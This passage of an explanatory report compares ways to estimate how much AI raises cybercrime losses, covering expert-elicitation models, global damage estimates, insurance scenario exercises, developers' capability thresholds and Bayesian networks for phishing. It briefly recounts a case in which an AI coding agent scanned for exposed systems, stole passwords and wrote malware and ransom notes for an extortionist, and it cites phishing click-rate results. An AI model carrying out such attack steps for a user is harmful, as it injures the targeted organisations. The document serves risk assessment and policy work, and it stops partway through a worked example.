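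At saturation, the estimated losses were higher still. The simulated experts often described a narrow bottleneck that limits attackers until AI overcomes it. In the large-infrastructure scenario, for example, they consistently wrote that the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), but they thought an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could.

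The table below breaks down the estimate for small-business ransomware, where the most likely total nearly doubled between the two levels. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| | AI of October 2025 | AI at saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Ransoms per year | $20 million ($1.3 million–$374 million) | $37 million ($4.2 million–$673 million) |
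| Recovery costs per year | $77 million ($6 million–$1.4 billion) | $155 million ($22 million–$2.3 billion) |

The most likely value for the overall probability of success rises by a factor of 2.7, although multiplying the most likely values for the individual stages would give a rise of less than 30%. The low ends of the stages' ranges rise much more. The 5th percentile goes from 10% to 23% for execution and from 18% to 25% for initial access. Much of the estimated gain therefore comes from the simulated experts ruling out very low success rates, and much less from higher best guesses.

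### Why it fell in two scenarios

In espionage and large-business ransomware, the expected loss with the AI of October 2025 was below the baseline. Murray and colleagues think two causes together explain this.

One is what the simulated experts called operational friction. They thought that AI tools of the time could mislead attackers or get in their way, making them less effective. In espionage they argued this about the attack as a whole, and in large-business ransomware about the size of the ransom. They acknowledged that a top intelligence service could probably limit the friction. But small reductions multiply just as small increases do, so if AI lowered each of the four risk factors by 10%, the expected loss would fall by 34%.

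The other cause is statistical. The simulated experts saw the baseline range for each factor, but in these scenarios they often gave a much narrower and more symmetrical one. If the baseline range has a long upper tail, cutting off the tail lowers the mean, even when the best guess goes up.

For example, a factor might have a most likely value of 10 and outer limits of 1 and 40, which gives a PERT mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely value to 11, with limits of 6 and 16, the new mean is (6 + 4 × 11 + 16) / 6 = 11. The mean has fallen by 19% even though the most likely value has risen by 10%. If the same thing happens to the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage, the expected loss falls by 46%, although the expert thinks AI makes all three worse for the victims.

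Murray and colleagues do not report how much of the fall came from each cause. They could find out by keeping the shape of each baseline range and scaling it by the change in the best guess. Until somebody does this, the fall is poor evidence that AI reduces losses from espionage. Friction is a weak explanation by itself, because spies would have to keep using AI that makes them worse at their jobs. That might happen for a while, but it would be surprising among the world's best-resourced attackers, who can stop using a tool that doesn't help. It is more reasonable to conclude that the simulated experts estimated little or no net benefit from AI in these two scenarios.

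At least one factor also fell in each of the data breach, initial access broker and denial-of-service scenarios, which Murray and colleagues again attribute to the narrow ranges. Increases in other factors outweighed these falls, so the uplift was still positive but probably too small.

The error can also go the other way. Baseline success rates often have a long lower tail. In small-business ransomware, privilege escalation has a most likely success rate of 70% and a range of 25% to 90%, so its mean is below 70%. An expert who kept the 70% but gave a narrow, symmetrical range would raise the mean without expecting AI to help. The size of the error therefore depends on how lopsided each baseline range was. This is a problem for comparing scenarios, the use Murray and colleagues most recommend.

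### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

SaferAI measures efficacy uplift as the expected probability of success with AI divided by the baseline probability, and volume uplift as the same ratio for the number of attempted attacks. If attempts rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a year and the success rate from 10% to 15%, both uplifts are 1.5. A security team would get more alerts from the extra attempts and, because of the higher success rate, would stop a smaller share of attacks.

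With the AI of October 2025, the probability of success rose in every scenario except data breach and espionage. At saturation it rose further in every scenario except espionage, where it stayed about the same. Volume uplift was largest in phishing and data breach at both levels. The number of espionage attacks fell with the October 2025 AI, probably for the same reasons as the total.

In the data breach scenario, AI did not make attacks more likely to succeed, but the expected loss still rose, in large part because there were many more attacks. In the large-business ransomware scenario, the expected loss fell even though attacks succeeded more often. This fits the simulated experts' view that AI would make it harder to obtain a large ransom.

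Target uplift is harder to measure, because there is no simple formula for it. SaferAI looked for it by comparing its two pairs of scenarios, in which similar attackers go after targets of different sizes:

| | Smaller target | Larger target |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 75–250 employees, revenue of $10 million–$50 million | Many hundreds to a few thousand employees, revenue of $250 million–$1 billion |
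| Infrastructure | Regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers | Multi-state electricity company with 7–9 million customers |

If AI helps ransomware gangs move from small companies to large ones, the number of gangs attacking large companies should grow, and so should their successes. SaferAI estimated little increase in the number of gangs and only a modest increase in their successes. Both grew more for small companies, so if anything AI made the gangs better at attacking the kind of victims they already had.

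In the infrastructure results, the number of attackers targeting large electricity companies grew relative to the number targeting small ones, especially between the October 2025 level and saturation. But successful attacks increased less against the large companies. Murray and colleagues see this as a possible sign of target uplift and say that it needs more direct modelling. The simulated experts estimated each scenario separately, and the models do not track individual groups from one kind of victim to another, so the additional attackers on large companies could be groups that previously attacked smaller ones, or they could be new.

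The method also cannot handle the most alarming kind of target uplift, in which attackers go after targets that are completely beyond their abilities today. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody attempts this now, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift factor still gives zero. Someone would have to estimate from scratch how many amateurs would try.

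### Which factors account for the change

SaferAI also calculated how much of each change in expected loss came from the number of attackers, the attempts, the success rate and the damage. It used Shapley attribution, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The calculation starts with every factor at its baseline value, switches the factors one at a time to their values with AI, and measures how much the expected loss changes at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each factor's contributions.

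In dollars, the order matters. Suppose that the baseline loss is $100 million and that AI multiplies the four factors by 1.5, 1.2, 2 and 1.1, so that the loss becomes 3.96 times as large. If the factor that doubles goes first, it adds $100 million. If it goes last, the loss has already reached $198 million and it adds $198 million. SaferAI avoids the problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Doubling then adds ln 2, or 0.69, wherever it comes in the order. Averaging over the orders changes nothing, and each factor's share is

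share = ln(mean with AI / baseline mean) / sum of the absolute values of these logarithms for all factors

For the same invented gains, this gives:

| Risk factor | Gain | Logarithm | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.2 | 0.18 | 13% |
| Probability of success | 2.0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Damage per success | 1.1 | 0.10 | 7% |
| Total | 3.96 | 1.38 | 100% (rounded) |

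If a factor falls, its share is negative. With one gain of 1.5 and one of 0.8, the shares are 65% and −35%.

No single factor was the main driver of risk in all nine of SaferAI's scenarios. The factor that mattered most in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or even fall. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts attributed this to a lack of infrastructure and the risk that more attacks would attract the police. This result differs from how people often imagine AI-assisted crime, with the same gangs launching far more attacks.

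In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about the models, someone writing as one of the modellers argues that this kind of explanation is a reason to estimate the factors separately. Experts who estimated only the final loss would not reveal what they thought would cause it. Modellers could ask them about the causes, but the commenter thinks an explicit structure makes the experts' disagreements clearer.

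The shares show how a change in the loss divides among the four factors but not how large the change is, so a scenario in which the loss rises by 4% can have the same shares as one in which it triples. SaferAI calculates them from the mean of each factor, so the simulated experts' narrow ranges distort the shares too. The product of the four means can also differ from the mean loss in the simulation, because an expert who gives a high figure for one factor may do so for the others.

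### Which stages of an attack gained most

SaferAI applied the same method to the stages that make up the probability of success. The report's executive summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the tactics where AI gave the most uplift. The results section adds lateral movement and privilege escalation. Murray and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they say the pattern varies between scenarios. Initial access was among the most important tactics in many scenarios at the October 2025 level, but in others its probability of success fell.

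A tactic may be missing from either list only because attackers were already good at it, which matters to a defender who uses the list to set priorities. In small-business ransomware, leaving out the stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time leaves exactly the five tactics named in the results section. Discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration had no opportunity to gain. The other scenarios had different baselines and stages, so this doesn't explain the whole result.

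Reconnaissance has a similar problem. Where SaferAI sets this stage at 100%, it counts any help AI gives in choosing victims under a later stage.

### How uncertain the totals are

In almost every scenario, the range of possible losses widened as AI ability increased. Murray and colleagues interpret this as a growing risk of very large losses. But part of the widening is automatic, because doubling every possible loss also doubles the gap between the high and low estimates, even if the experts are no less certain.

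In the small-business ransomware model, the range of estimated losses widens in dollars but narrows relative to the size of the loss as AI capability rises from the October 2025 level to saturation. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles grows from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th falls from about 200 to 96. The simulated experts became more confident that the loss would be substantial. In the human experts' estimates for this scenario, extreme losses instead became more prominent as the AI became more capable.

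SaferAI used a measure called Borgonovo's delta to find out where the uncertainty comes from. The measure compares the full range of possible losses with the range that would remain if one factor were known. No single factor explained the range, and Murray and colleagues conclude that all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

In the published figures for small-business ransomware with the AI of October 2025, the 95th percentile is 34 times the 5th for the probability of success, 16 times for the number of groups, 8 times for the attempts per group and 7 times for recovery costs, which make up most of the damage. If the factors are independent and their ranges are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, learning the exact number of groups would reduce the 200-fold range of total estimated harm to about 90-fold. Learning the exact probability of success would reduce it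 to about 50-fold. Success rates therefore look like the best data to collect first, but even perfect data on them would leave a wide range, for example from $20 million to $1 billion.

The error bars on the uplift charts leave out some of this uncertainty. They cover the middle half of the possible losses with AI, divided by the mean baseline loss. Dividing by a single figure ignores the uncertainty in the baseline, where the number of groups alone ranges from 1 to 40.

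## Estimating from total losses instead of attack stages

SaferAI's high estimate for small-business ransomware is about 200 times its low one, largely because the model multiplies so many uncertain numbers. Other researchers start from the total instead. They estimate what cybercrime costs now and then ask how much AI would add:

Added annual damage = current annual damage × percentage increase due to AI

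Victims can report what they lost, but no published statistic gives the share of ransomware groups that get past a company's detection software. Total losses also include kinds of attack that no modeller thought to list, as long as the victims noticed them. Analysts can therefore compare the total with a limit on total damage, which they cannot do with SaferAI's nine selected scenarios. An expert who estimates a single percentage can also allow for anything that seems important, including better defences, without fitting it into one of four factors.

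### What cybercrime costs now

Published estimates of annual cybercrime losses range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures predicted that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion in 2025 (Braue, 2025, *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*). *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?*, a LessWrong post, describes an unsuccessful search for the method behind claims of this size.

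In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates, 20 of which they calculated from other people's data. One of the largest, $22.5 trillion, or about 22% of world GDP, came from a 2018 RAND model. RAND took the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually severe, and applied it to whole sectors of the economy. Lukosiute and colleagues treat the resulting figure as a theoretical maximum.

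Their own estimate covers online fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud. It has three parts:

| Part of the total | Main evidence | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Money that individuals lose | Survey of about 10,000 American adults, 2020 | $200 billion |
| Losses and response costs of businesses and public bodies | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 2025 | $200 billion |
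| Spending on prevention | Market research on cybersecurity spending | $100 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion |

The 90% confidence interval for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion, though the report's outline gives $200 billion to $550 billion. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security, and it has not had formal peer review.

The business figure shows how much guesswork remains. In the British survey, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack within a year, and 16% of those suffered a material consequence such as stolen money. Their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, that is $726 each. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to allow for other incidents in the same year, by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale from Britain's GDP to the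 world's:

$726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

The estimate of $200 billion in business losses comes from multiplying about $59 billion, the losses from each business's worst incident, by 3 and rounding. The 3 is a subjective judgment. Businesses that were attacked averaged about 20 attacks a year, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 1, if only the worst incident did any damage, to 20, if every incident was equally bad. That range puts business losses between about $59 billion and $1.2 trillion. Estimating from total losses still requires multiplying uncertain numbers, although several of them come from a survey or a census.

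The figure for individuals starts from an average loss of $49 per American adult across six kinds of crime. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of that, and only about 1% of respondents had lost money to it. To cover other crimes, Lukosiute and colleagues divide by the six crimes' share of all cybercrime. They list this share as 14% but use 30% in the calculation. Their inputs give about $207 billion with 30%. Using 14% instead would give about $445 billion and raise the overall total to roughly $745 billion, which is still within their interval.

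### Correcting for unreported crime

Most victims never go to the police. Lukosiute and colleagues deal with this mainly by using surveys of random samples of people and businesses, which cover both reported and unreported losses.

Lukosiute and colleagues also make a separate estimate from complaints to the FBI, which they correct for unreported losses. Americans and others reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A former head of its complaint centre had said that only 10% to 12% of victims file a complaint, so they multiply by 10, and then by 3.8 to scale from American to world GDP, which gives $631 billion. But people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, in which case 10 is too high. If victims reported 90% of losses, the world total would be only $70 billion. The FBI figures also cover only direct losses, so they are a rough check on the $500 billion estimate.

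### How large an increase would matter

Lukosiute and colleagues compare their total with the amounts that AI developers and lawmakers use to describe catastrophic harm. OpenAI's safety policy uses "hundreds of billions" of dollars, while xAI and California's SB 53, a law on AI developers, use $1 billion. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI would have to increase it by 20% to add $100 billion, but by only 0.2% to add $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues call a 20% increase relatively modest and think AI could cause it by making existing attacks more efficient.

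The percentages depend heavily on the baseline, however:

| Added damage per year | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

At the low end of the interval, AI would have to double cybercrime to add $100 billion, which few people would call a modest increase. Developers' policies also mostly concern single disasters, whereas this total adds up many small crimes. The 2017 WannaCry attack, one of the most damaging on record, cost at most about $10 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues leave open whether a policy written for single disasters should also cover $100 billion of extra fraud and ransomware spread over a year.

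Other researchers have begun to use the estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses $500 billion as the baseline for calibrating cyber thresholds, and treats which AI abilities could increase the damage as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### Why a rise of a few per cent would not show

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete and ambiguous to detect gradual AI-driven increases directly. They estimate annual losses at $500 billion, with an interval $900 billion wide. If they repeated the exercise next year and got $515 billion, a 3% rise, they could not tell whether cybercrime had grown. Even a 20% rise, to $600 billion, would be well inside the interval, so AI could add $100 billion a year without anyone being able to detect it in the total.

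The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the errors would be the same each year. If 32 is the wrong factor for scaling from Britain to the world, it distorts both years' estimates by the same proportion and cancels out of the percentage change. Repeating one survey could therefore show a trend even if the level of losses stayed very uncertain.

But the survey is noisy too. Of the 2,180 British businesses, only about 150 would have had a breach with a material consequence. Ignoring the survey's weighting, an extra £37,000 loss at one of them would have raised the average loss by 3%. Fewer than 80 businesses with at least 250 employees gave cost data, so the average could also change a lot if the sample happened to include a very large company.

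A real rise in recorded losses would also not show that AI had caused it. Cryptocurrency and investment fraud have grown a lot since 2020, and a change in definitions can raise the recorded total without any new crime. Defenders also use AI, so if attackers' use raised losses by 5% and defenders' use lowered them by about as much, the total would stay flat even though attackers were getting substantial help.

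Lukosiute and colleagues leave the percentage increase to later research. They suggest picking a representative set of attacks and watching each for signs of AI use, such as AI-generated code in malware or changes in how many people fraud operations employ. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then judge whether the increase had passed some level, such as 20%, for a given type of crime. Estimating the percentage this way would again require dividing cybercrime into kinds of attack, though much less finely than SaferAI does.

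### Asking experts for the damage directly

Experts could also skip the stages and estimate the total damage directly. A commenter named Fabien proposed this under SaferAI's LessWrong post about its models. He suggested showing cybersecurity experts everything a new AI system can do before its wide release and asking them for the median annual risk. He guessed that this would estimate the total better than SaferAI's calculation, especially when the experts know much more about the system than its benchmark scores. He also objected to SaferAI's formula. He still wanted experts to explain their answers, with explicit models if they liked, so that others could check them.

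Jakub Krys replied for the modellers that experts in SaferAI's workshops had said narrow questions were easier to reason about, and that agreement on them was also easier to reach. He cited a textbook on expert judgment that refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which more detailed questions produced better estimates, but he acknowledged that those results might not apply here. He was also unsure whether the gain from narrow questions remains after the modellers combine the answers.

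Fabien thought easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that if experts agree on every stage but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the stages fit together, and the modeller has hidden that disagreement by choosing the structure for them. Krys answered that experts who are asked for a total may be picturing different attacks, so their disagreement could come from reading the question differently. He conceded that averaging over many interpretations might be good, and said SaferAI had not tested it.

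Fabien's argument about the total is persuasive, but neither of them had evidence from AI-enabled attacks. It would be simple to design a comparison in which the same experts estimate both the stages and the total, to see how far apart their answers are. Krys said SaferAI would like to do this and use the direct estimates to calibrate the detailed ones, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

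The question would need careful wording, because SaferAI calculates an average loss and Fabien asked for a median. Suppose an expert sees a 90% chance that AI adds $10 billion next year and a 10% chance that it adds $500 billion. The median is $10 billion, but the average is $59 billion. Asking only for the median would leave out the $500 billion outcome, which accounts for most of the expected harm.

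### Scenarios from insurers and economists

Insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government copy an exercise it runs for terrorism. Under a programme Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, the Treasury describes one imaginary attack a year in detail, and insurers estimate what they and the government would pay. A contractor combines the estimates and sends them to the Treasury without the insurers' names. The exercise has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers in the market, and at least 90% have responded.

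In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, use malware to disable a large cloud provider. The instructions specify the coordinates of the crash and a cloud outage of up to a week. Modelled losses from another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes, through which the Treasury and insurers would gradually build expertise.

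As Carpenter and colleagues describe it, the terrorism exercise produces a scenario and a loss but no probability, so it answers only two of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. If the nuclear attack had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, its expected annual loss would be $240 million, and at one in 50 it would be $4.8 billion. (Both probabilities are invented.) The missing probability weakens one of their arguments, that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes, because insurers can do that only if someone asks them how likely each catastrophe is.

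The earlier theoretical paper behind the proposal does include that step. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, would have one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate both their likelihood and their cost. They begin with a standard insurance model, in which the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the number of catastrophes is independent of their size, the expected annual loss is the average number per year times the average loss. Carpenter and colleagues stress that nobody can fill in either number for a catastrophe that nobody has imagined, so they would repeat the exercise continually to make that category smaller.

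Underwriters would still have little data on which to base their probabilities. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies missing data on the frequency and severity of losses as a basic obstacle to pricing AI risks, and recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's. Insurers also see only a small part of cyber losses. The Bank for International Settlements gives an estimate of 1% for the insured share worldwide, though this depends on which of the widely differing estimates of total losses one uses. An AI exercise would therefore have to include questions about uninsured losses too.

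The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) has already listed ways AI could lead to claims under each class of insurance. In one aviation scenario, an attacker uses AI to disrupt an aircraft's infotainment system, which delays flights and leads to a claim. Such a list helps insurers find policies under which they might have to pay for AI-enabled attacks without having planned for it.

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on which disaster the analyst picks. Insurance Post's *Extreme cyber attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy, says Lloyd's* reports an older study that estimated losses of $53 billion from a major global cyberattack, less than a quarter of the figure for the attack on nuclear plants. GovAI has also started from a level of harm and worked back to the event that would cause it. According to its *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe found in July 2026 that an attack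 on the American power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to be catastrophic. That is 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

Economists have focused more on who would bear the losses. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow collects the costs of past incidents, such as the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. She expects AI to increase such losses but does not estimate by how much. A world total would not show how the losses are distributed. Surnow argues that small companies and foreign ones may suffer most, because large American companies have better access to the most capable AI for defence.

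### What a single total leaves out

Suppose two experts both expect AI to increase cybercrime by 20%. One thinks fraudsters will write more convincing messages, and the other thinks ransomware groups will find software flaws faster. Both predict an extra $100 billion a year, but they would want different safeguards. A developer considering a filter that blocks requests for attack code cannot tell from the total whether the filter would prevent most of the damage or hardly any of it.

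A direct estimate of total losses also isn't linked to test results, so its users have to consult the experts again whenever a new AI system comes out. SaferAI's lookup table avoids this.

Insurance scenarios also don't measure how much AI contributes to losses. Carpenter and colleagues argue that existing loss estimates would carry over to AI, because a given kind of disaster does similar damage whether or not AI played a part in it. For example, a week without a major cloud provider costs its customers the same however the attackers got in.

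## Capability thresholds without a loss figure, and Bayesian networks to inform them

Insurers need a loss figure to set a price, but AI developers don't need one to decide whether a system needs more safeguards. They test what the system can do in cyberattacks and compare the results with a capability threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum do this. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it published the paper.

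In the report's wording, OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A system reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do that by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A system reaches "Critical" if it can build working exploits for zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

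Amazon's threshold depends more on the user's skill. A system reaches it if it gives a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, enough help to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

Most of the members' thresholds concern AI that either enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out an entire attack by itself. To decide what to test, companies start from the worst outcomes they can think of, such as a repeat of the destructive NotPetya malware attack. They then list the steps an attacker would have to take and look for the ones where attackers usually get stuck. SaferAI's method starts in much the same way, but the companies go straight from those steps to testing the AI system, without estimating the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the losses.

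### Why a developer might do without a loss estimate

A developer can test capability before release, while losses appear only afterwards and depend on what criminals, victims and defenders do. By the time anyone has good data on losses, attackers may have been using the system for a year. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that thresholds based on risk would measure the danger more directly, but considers them hard to apply reliably because future risks are uncertain. The computing power used to train a system is easier to measure than capability or risk, but more of it doesn't always mean more risk. The Forum's report suggests using computing power to choose which systems to examine, then comparing each with a reference system to see whether its abilities differ materially.

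SaferAI's results support the case for capability thresholds. It estimated that ransomware attacks on small businesses, with the AI of late 2025, would cause losses of between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year. The most likely figure, $103 million, looks more exact than it is. A developer that had promised to act when losses reached $100 million could have argued for months about whether it had to. It would be harder to dispute a test in which the system broke into a well-defended network.

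But a developer that sets a capability threshold is still judging harm. Drawing the line at automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets makes sense only if those attacks would do much more damage than attacks on poorly defended ones. OpenAI presumably thought so, but its threshold doesn't include an estimate of the difference, so outsiders have no figure to dispute. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that set these thresholds, also lists how test performance translates into risk as an open question, so nobody yet knows how good a proxy capability is for harm.

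### Reasoning from the cost of an attack

Google DeepMind chooses what to test by considering attackers' costs, without estimating total harm. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) describes how the company analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from 20 countries, and sorted them into seven typical kinds, including phishing, malware and denial of service. It then looked for the stages at which AI could most reduce the attacker's costs, and wrote 50 test challenges covering an attack from start to finish.

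In an invented example, an attack costs a criminal group $100,000: $60,000 to find and exploit a flaw, $30,000 to move through the network unnoticed and $10,000 for everything else. AI that halves the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw saves the group $30,000, three times as much as AI that eliminates the $10,000 in other costs. A tester with limited time should therefore first test how well AI can find and exploit flaws, and can make that choice without knowing how many victims there are or what they lose.

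Flynn and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of early 2025 were unlikely, by themselves, to give attackers breakthrough abilities. That conclusion is a year and a half old and provides little evidence about current systems. They also found that existing tests often overlooked evasion (hiding from defenders) and persistence, although AI could be particularly useful for both, and this criticism may be less out of date. SaferAI's small-business ransomware model has no separate stage for either.

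The saving alone isn't enough to estimate how much crime will increase. A group would attempt an attack that brings in $2 million whether it costs $100,000 or $70,000. But if the attack brings in $80,000, the same saving turns a loss into a profit, and new groups may start. Estimating how many more attacks will result from lower costs requires knowing how many possible attacks are close to breaking even. This means estimating the number of attempts, much as SaferAI does.

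### Criticism of the current thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity try to keep the link to test results while adding probabilities. They first reviewed the thresholds that AI companies had published and found that the companies use similar elements, such as the attacker's skill, zero-days and full automation, but define them loosely.

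Much of the problem is that the companies don't define words like "meaningful", "material" and "significant". The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges this ambiguity, which leaves room for different readings. The two reports came out about a month apart and cover many of the same frameworks, but the industry report concludes that the thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled ones. Jackson and colleagues list only Microsoft as covering low-skilled attackers, and Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as covering highly skilled ones.

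Companies also tend to compare a new system with the AI that is already available. Amazon, for example, counts only the help a system gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Jackson and colleagues object that this can make growing danger seem normal. If each of ten successive systems raises the risk by 10%, no single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by 2.6. The comparison makes some sense for a single developer, because withholding a system protects few people if attackers can download an equally good one, but every developer can use this argument to excuse a release.

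Many thresholds also leave unclear who is using the AI. An expert who corrects the AI's mistakes might get it to break into a hardened network when a novice could not. A company that tests the AI without an expert may therefore underestimate the risk.

Jackson and colleagues think companies concentrate too much on spectacular new abilities and too little on common attacks that AI makes somewhat easier. They describe a case from early 2025 that Anthropic investigated, where a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The AI scanned for exposed remote-access systems, stole passwords, and wrote malware and ransom notes. A threshold for discovering zero-days would not cover these methods. The criticism applies less to Meta, which has a threshold for large-scale fraud, and to Microsoft, whose "medium" level covers low-skilled attackers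 who use AI for phishing.

Their most basic objection is to the yes-or-no cut-off, because a developer treats a system as dangerous above the line and safe below it. The developer must still make a yes-or-no decision about release, but with a probability it could see a threshold approaching and revise the figure as evidence came in.

### Numbers that companies have already used

A few companies have put numbers in their frameworks. Jackson and colleagues found these:

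| Company | What the number measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Cost to an expert attacker of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure | Falls at least tenfold |
| Meta | Average time that expert human teams would need to find the vulnerabilities | One month or more |
| OpenAI (2023 draft) | Productivity of people doing important cyber tasks | More than doubles |
| xAI | Harm from a catastrophic malicious use | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

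OpenAI later dropped its figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. Only xAI's figure measures harm. But when Jackson and colleagues reviewed xAI's framework, the company relied on a "basic refusal policy" against cyber misuse and had not yet set capability thresholds for it.

None of the four numbers is a probability, and they are in different units, so nobody can tell which company is strictest. Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. In the $100,000 attack above, an AI system that made finding and exploiting a flaw free would cut the cost of the whole attack to $40,000, a 2.5-fold reduction, but it would cut the cost of finding the flaw by far more than tenfold. Whether the system crosses a tenfold threshold depends on which cost the company measures.

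### A Bayesian network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues propose that researchers use Bayesian networks to break thresholds like these into parts they can measure. Each node in a network is a variable with a few possible states, such as an email filter that might be weak or strong. An arrow from one variable to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. A variable with no incoming arrows needs one set of probabilities, while any other variable needs a set for every combination of states of the variables that affect it.

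They begin with a sample threshold, which a system crosses if its knowledge, tool use and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if the threat landscape changes rapidly or dramatically. They divide attackers' methods into six areas, including reconnaissance, exploit development and social engineering (manipulating people). They develop an example for phishing, in which the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

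The table gives the main variables, with the kinds of evidence that could inform each one:

| Variable | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI linguistic mastery | How well the AI system writes | Capability tests, red-teaming |
| Lure credibility | How convincing the message is | Experiments with real recipients |
| Threat-actor profile | Who is attacking | Reports on known groups and misuse |
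| Technical email filtering | Whether software stops the message | Tests of filters on AI-written messages |
| Defense detection rate | How often defenders notice an attack | Tests of detection tools, incident data |
| Defender adaptation speed | How quickly defences improve | How often organisations update their detection software |

Some variables have more than two states. For example, the variable for growth in phishing volume due to AI has four states, and their probabilities could depend on how easily attackers can get suitable AI tools and how well existing detection works.

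The network includes defenders, so it can represent both attackers and defenders using AI. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues (2024) in which AI wrote phishing messages about as well as human experts did. About 54% of recipients clicked on the AI-written messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. In the same research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. A capability threshold based only on how well AI writes phishing messages would not account for how well it detects them.

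### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities can come from past incidents, academic studies, tests of AI systems and expert opinion. To combine opinion with data, a modeller can treat an expert's estimate as if it were a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks employees will open 30% of a certain kind of email, and the modeller gives that opinion the weight of 20 emails. It then counts as 6 openings out of 20. If a company sends 30 test emails and its employees open 15, the new estimate is

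(6 + 15) / (20 + 30) = 42%

If the opinion had the weight of 200 emails, the estimate would rise only to 33%. When data are scarce, as they are for AI-enabled attacks, the estimate therefore depends heavily on how much the modeller thinks the expert knows.

Jackson and colleagues warn that the available data can also be biased. Security companies publish many of the statistics on phishing, and they have a commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of source, which helps only if the sources don't all err in the same direction.

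### A test result enters the network

A small version of the phishing network shows how an update works. All the figures are invented except the click rates of 54% and 12%, which stand in for the chance that an employee opens the email.

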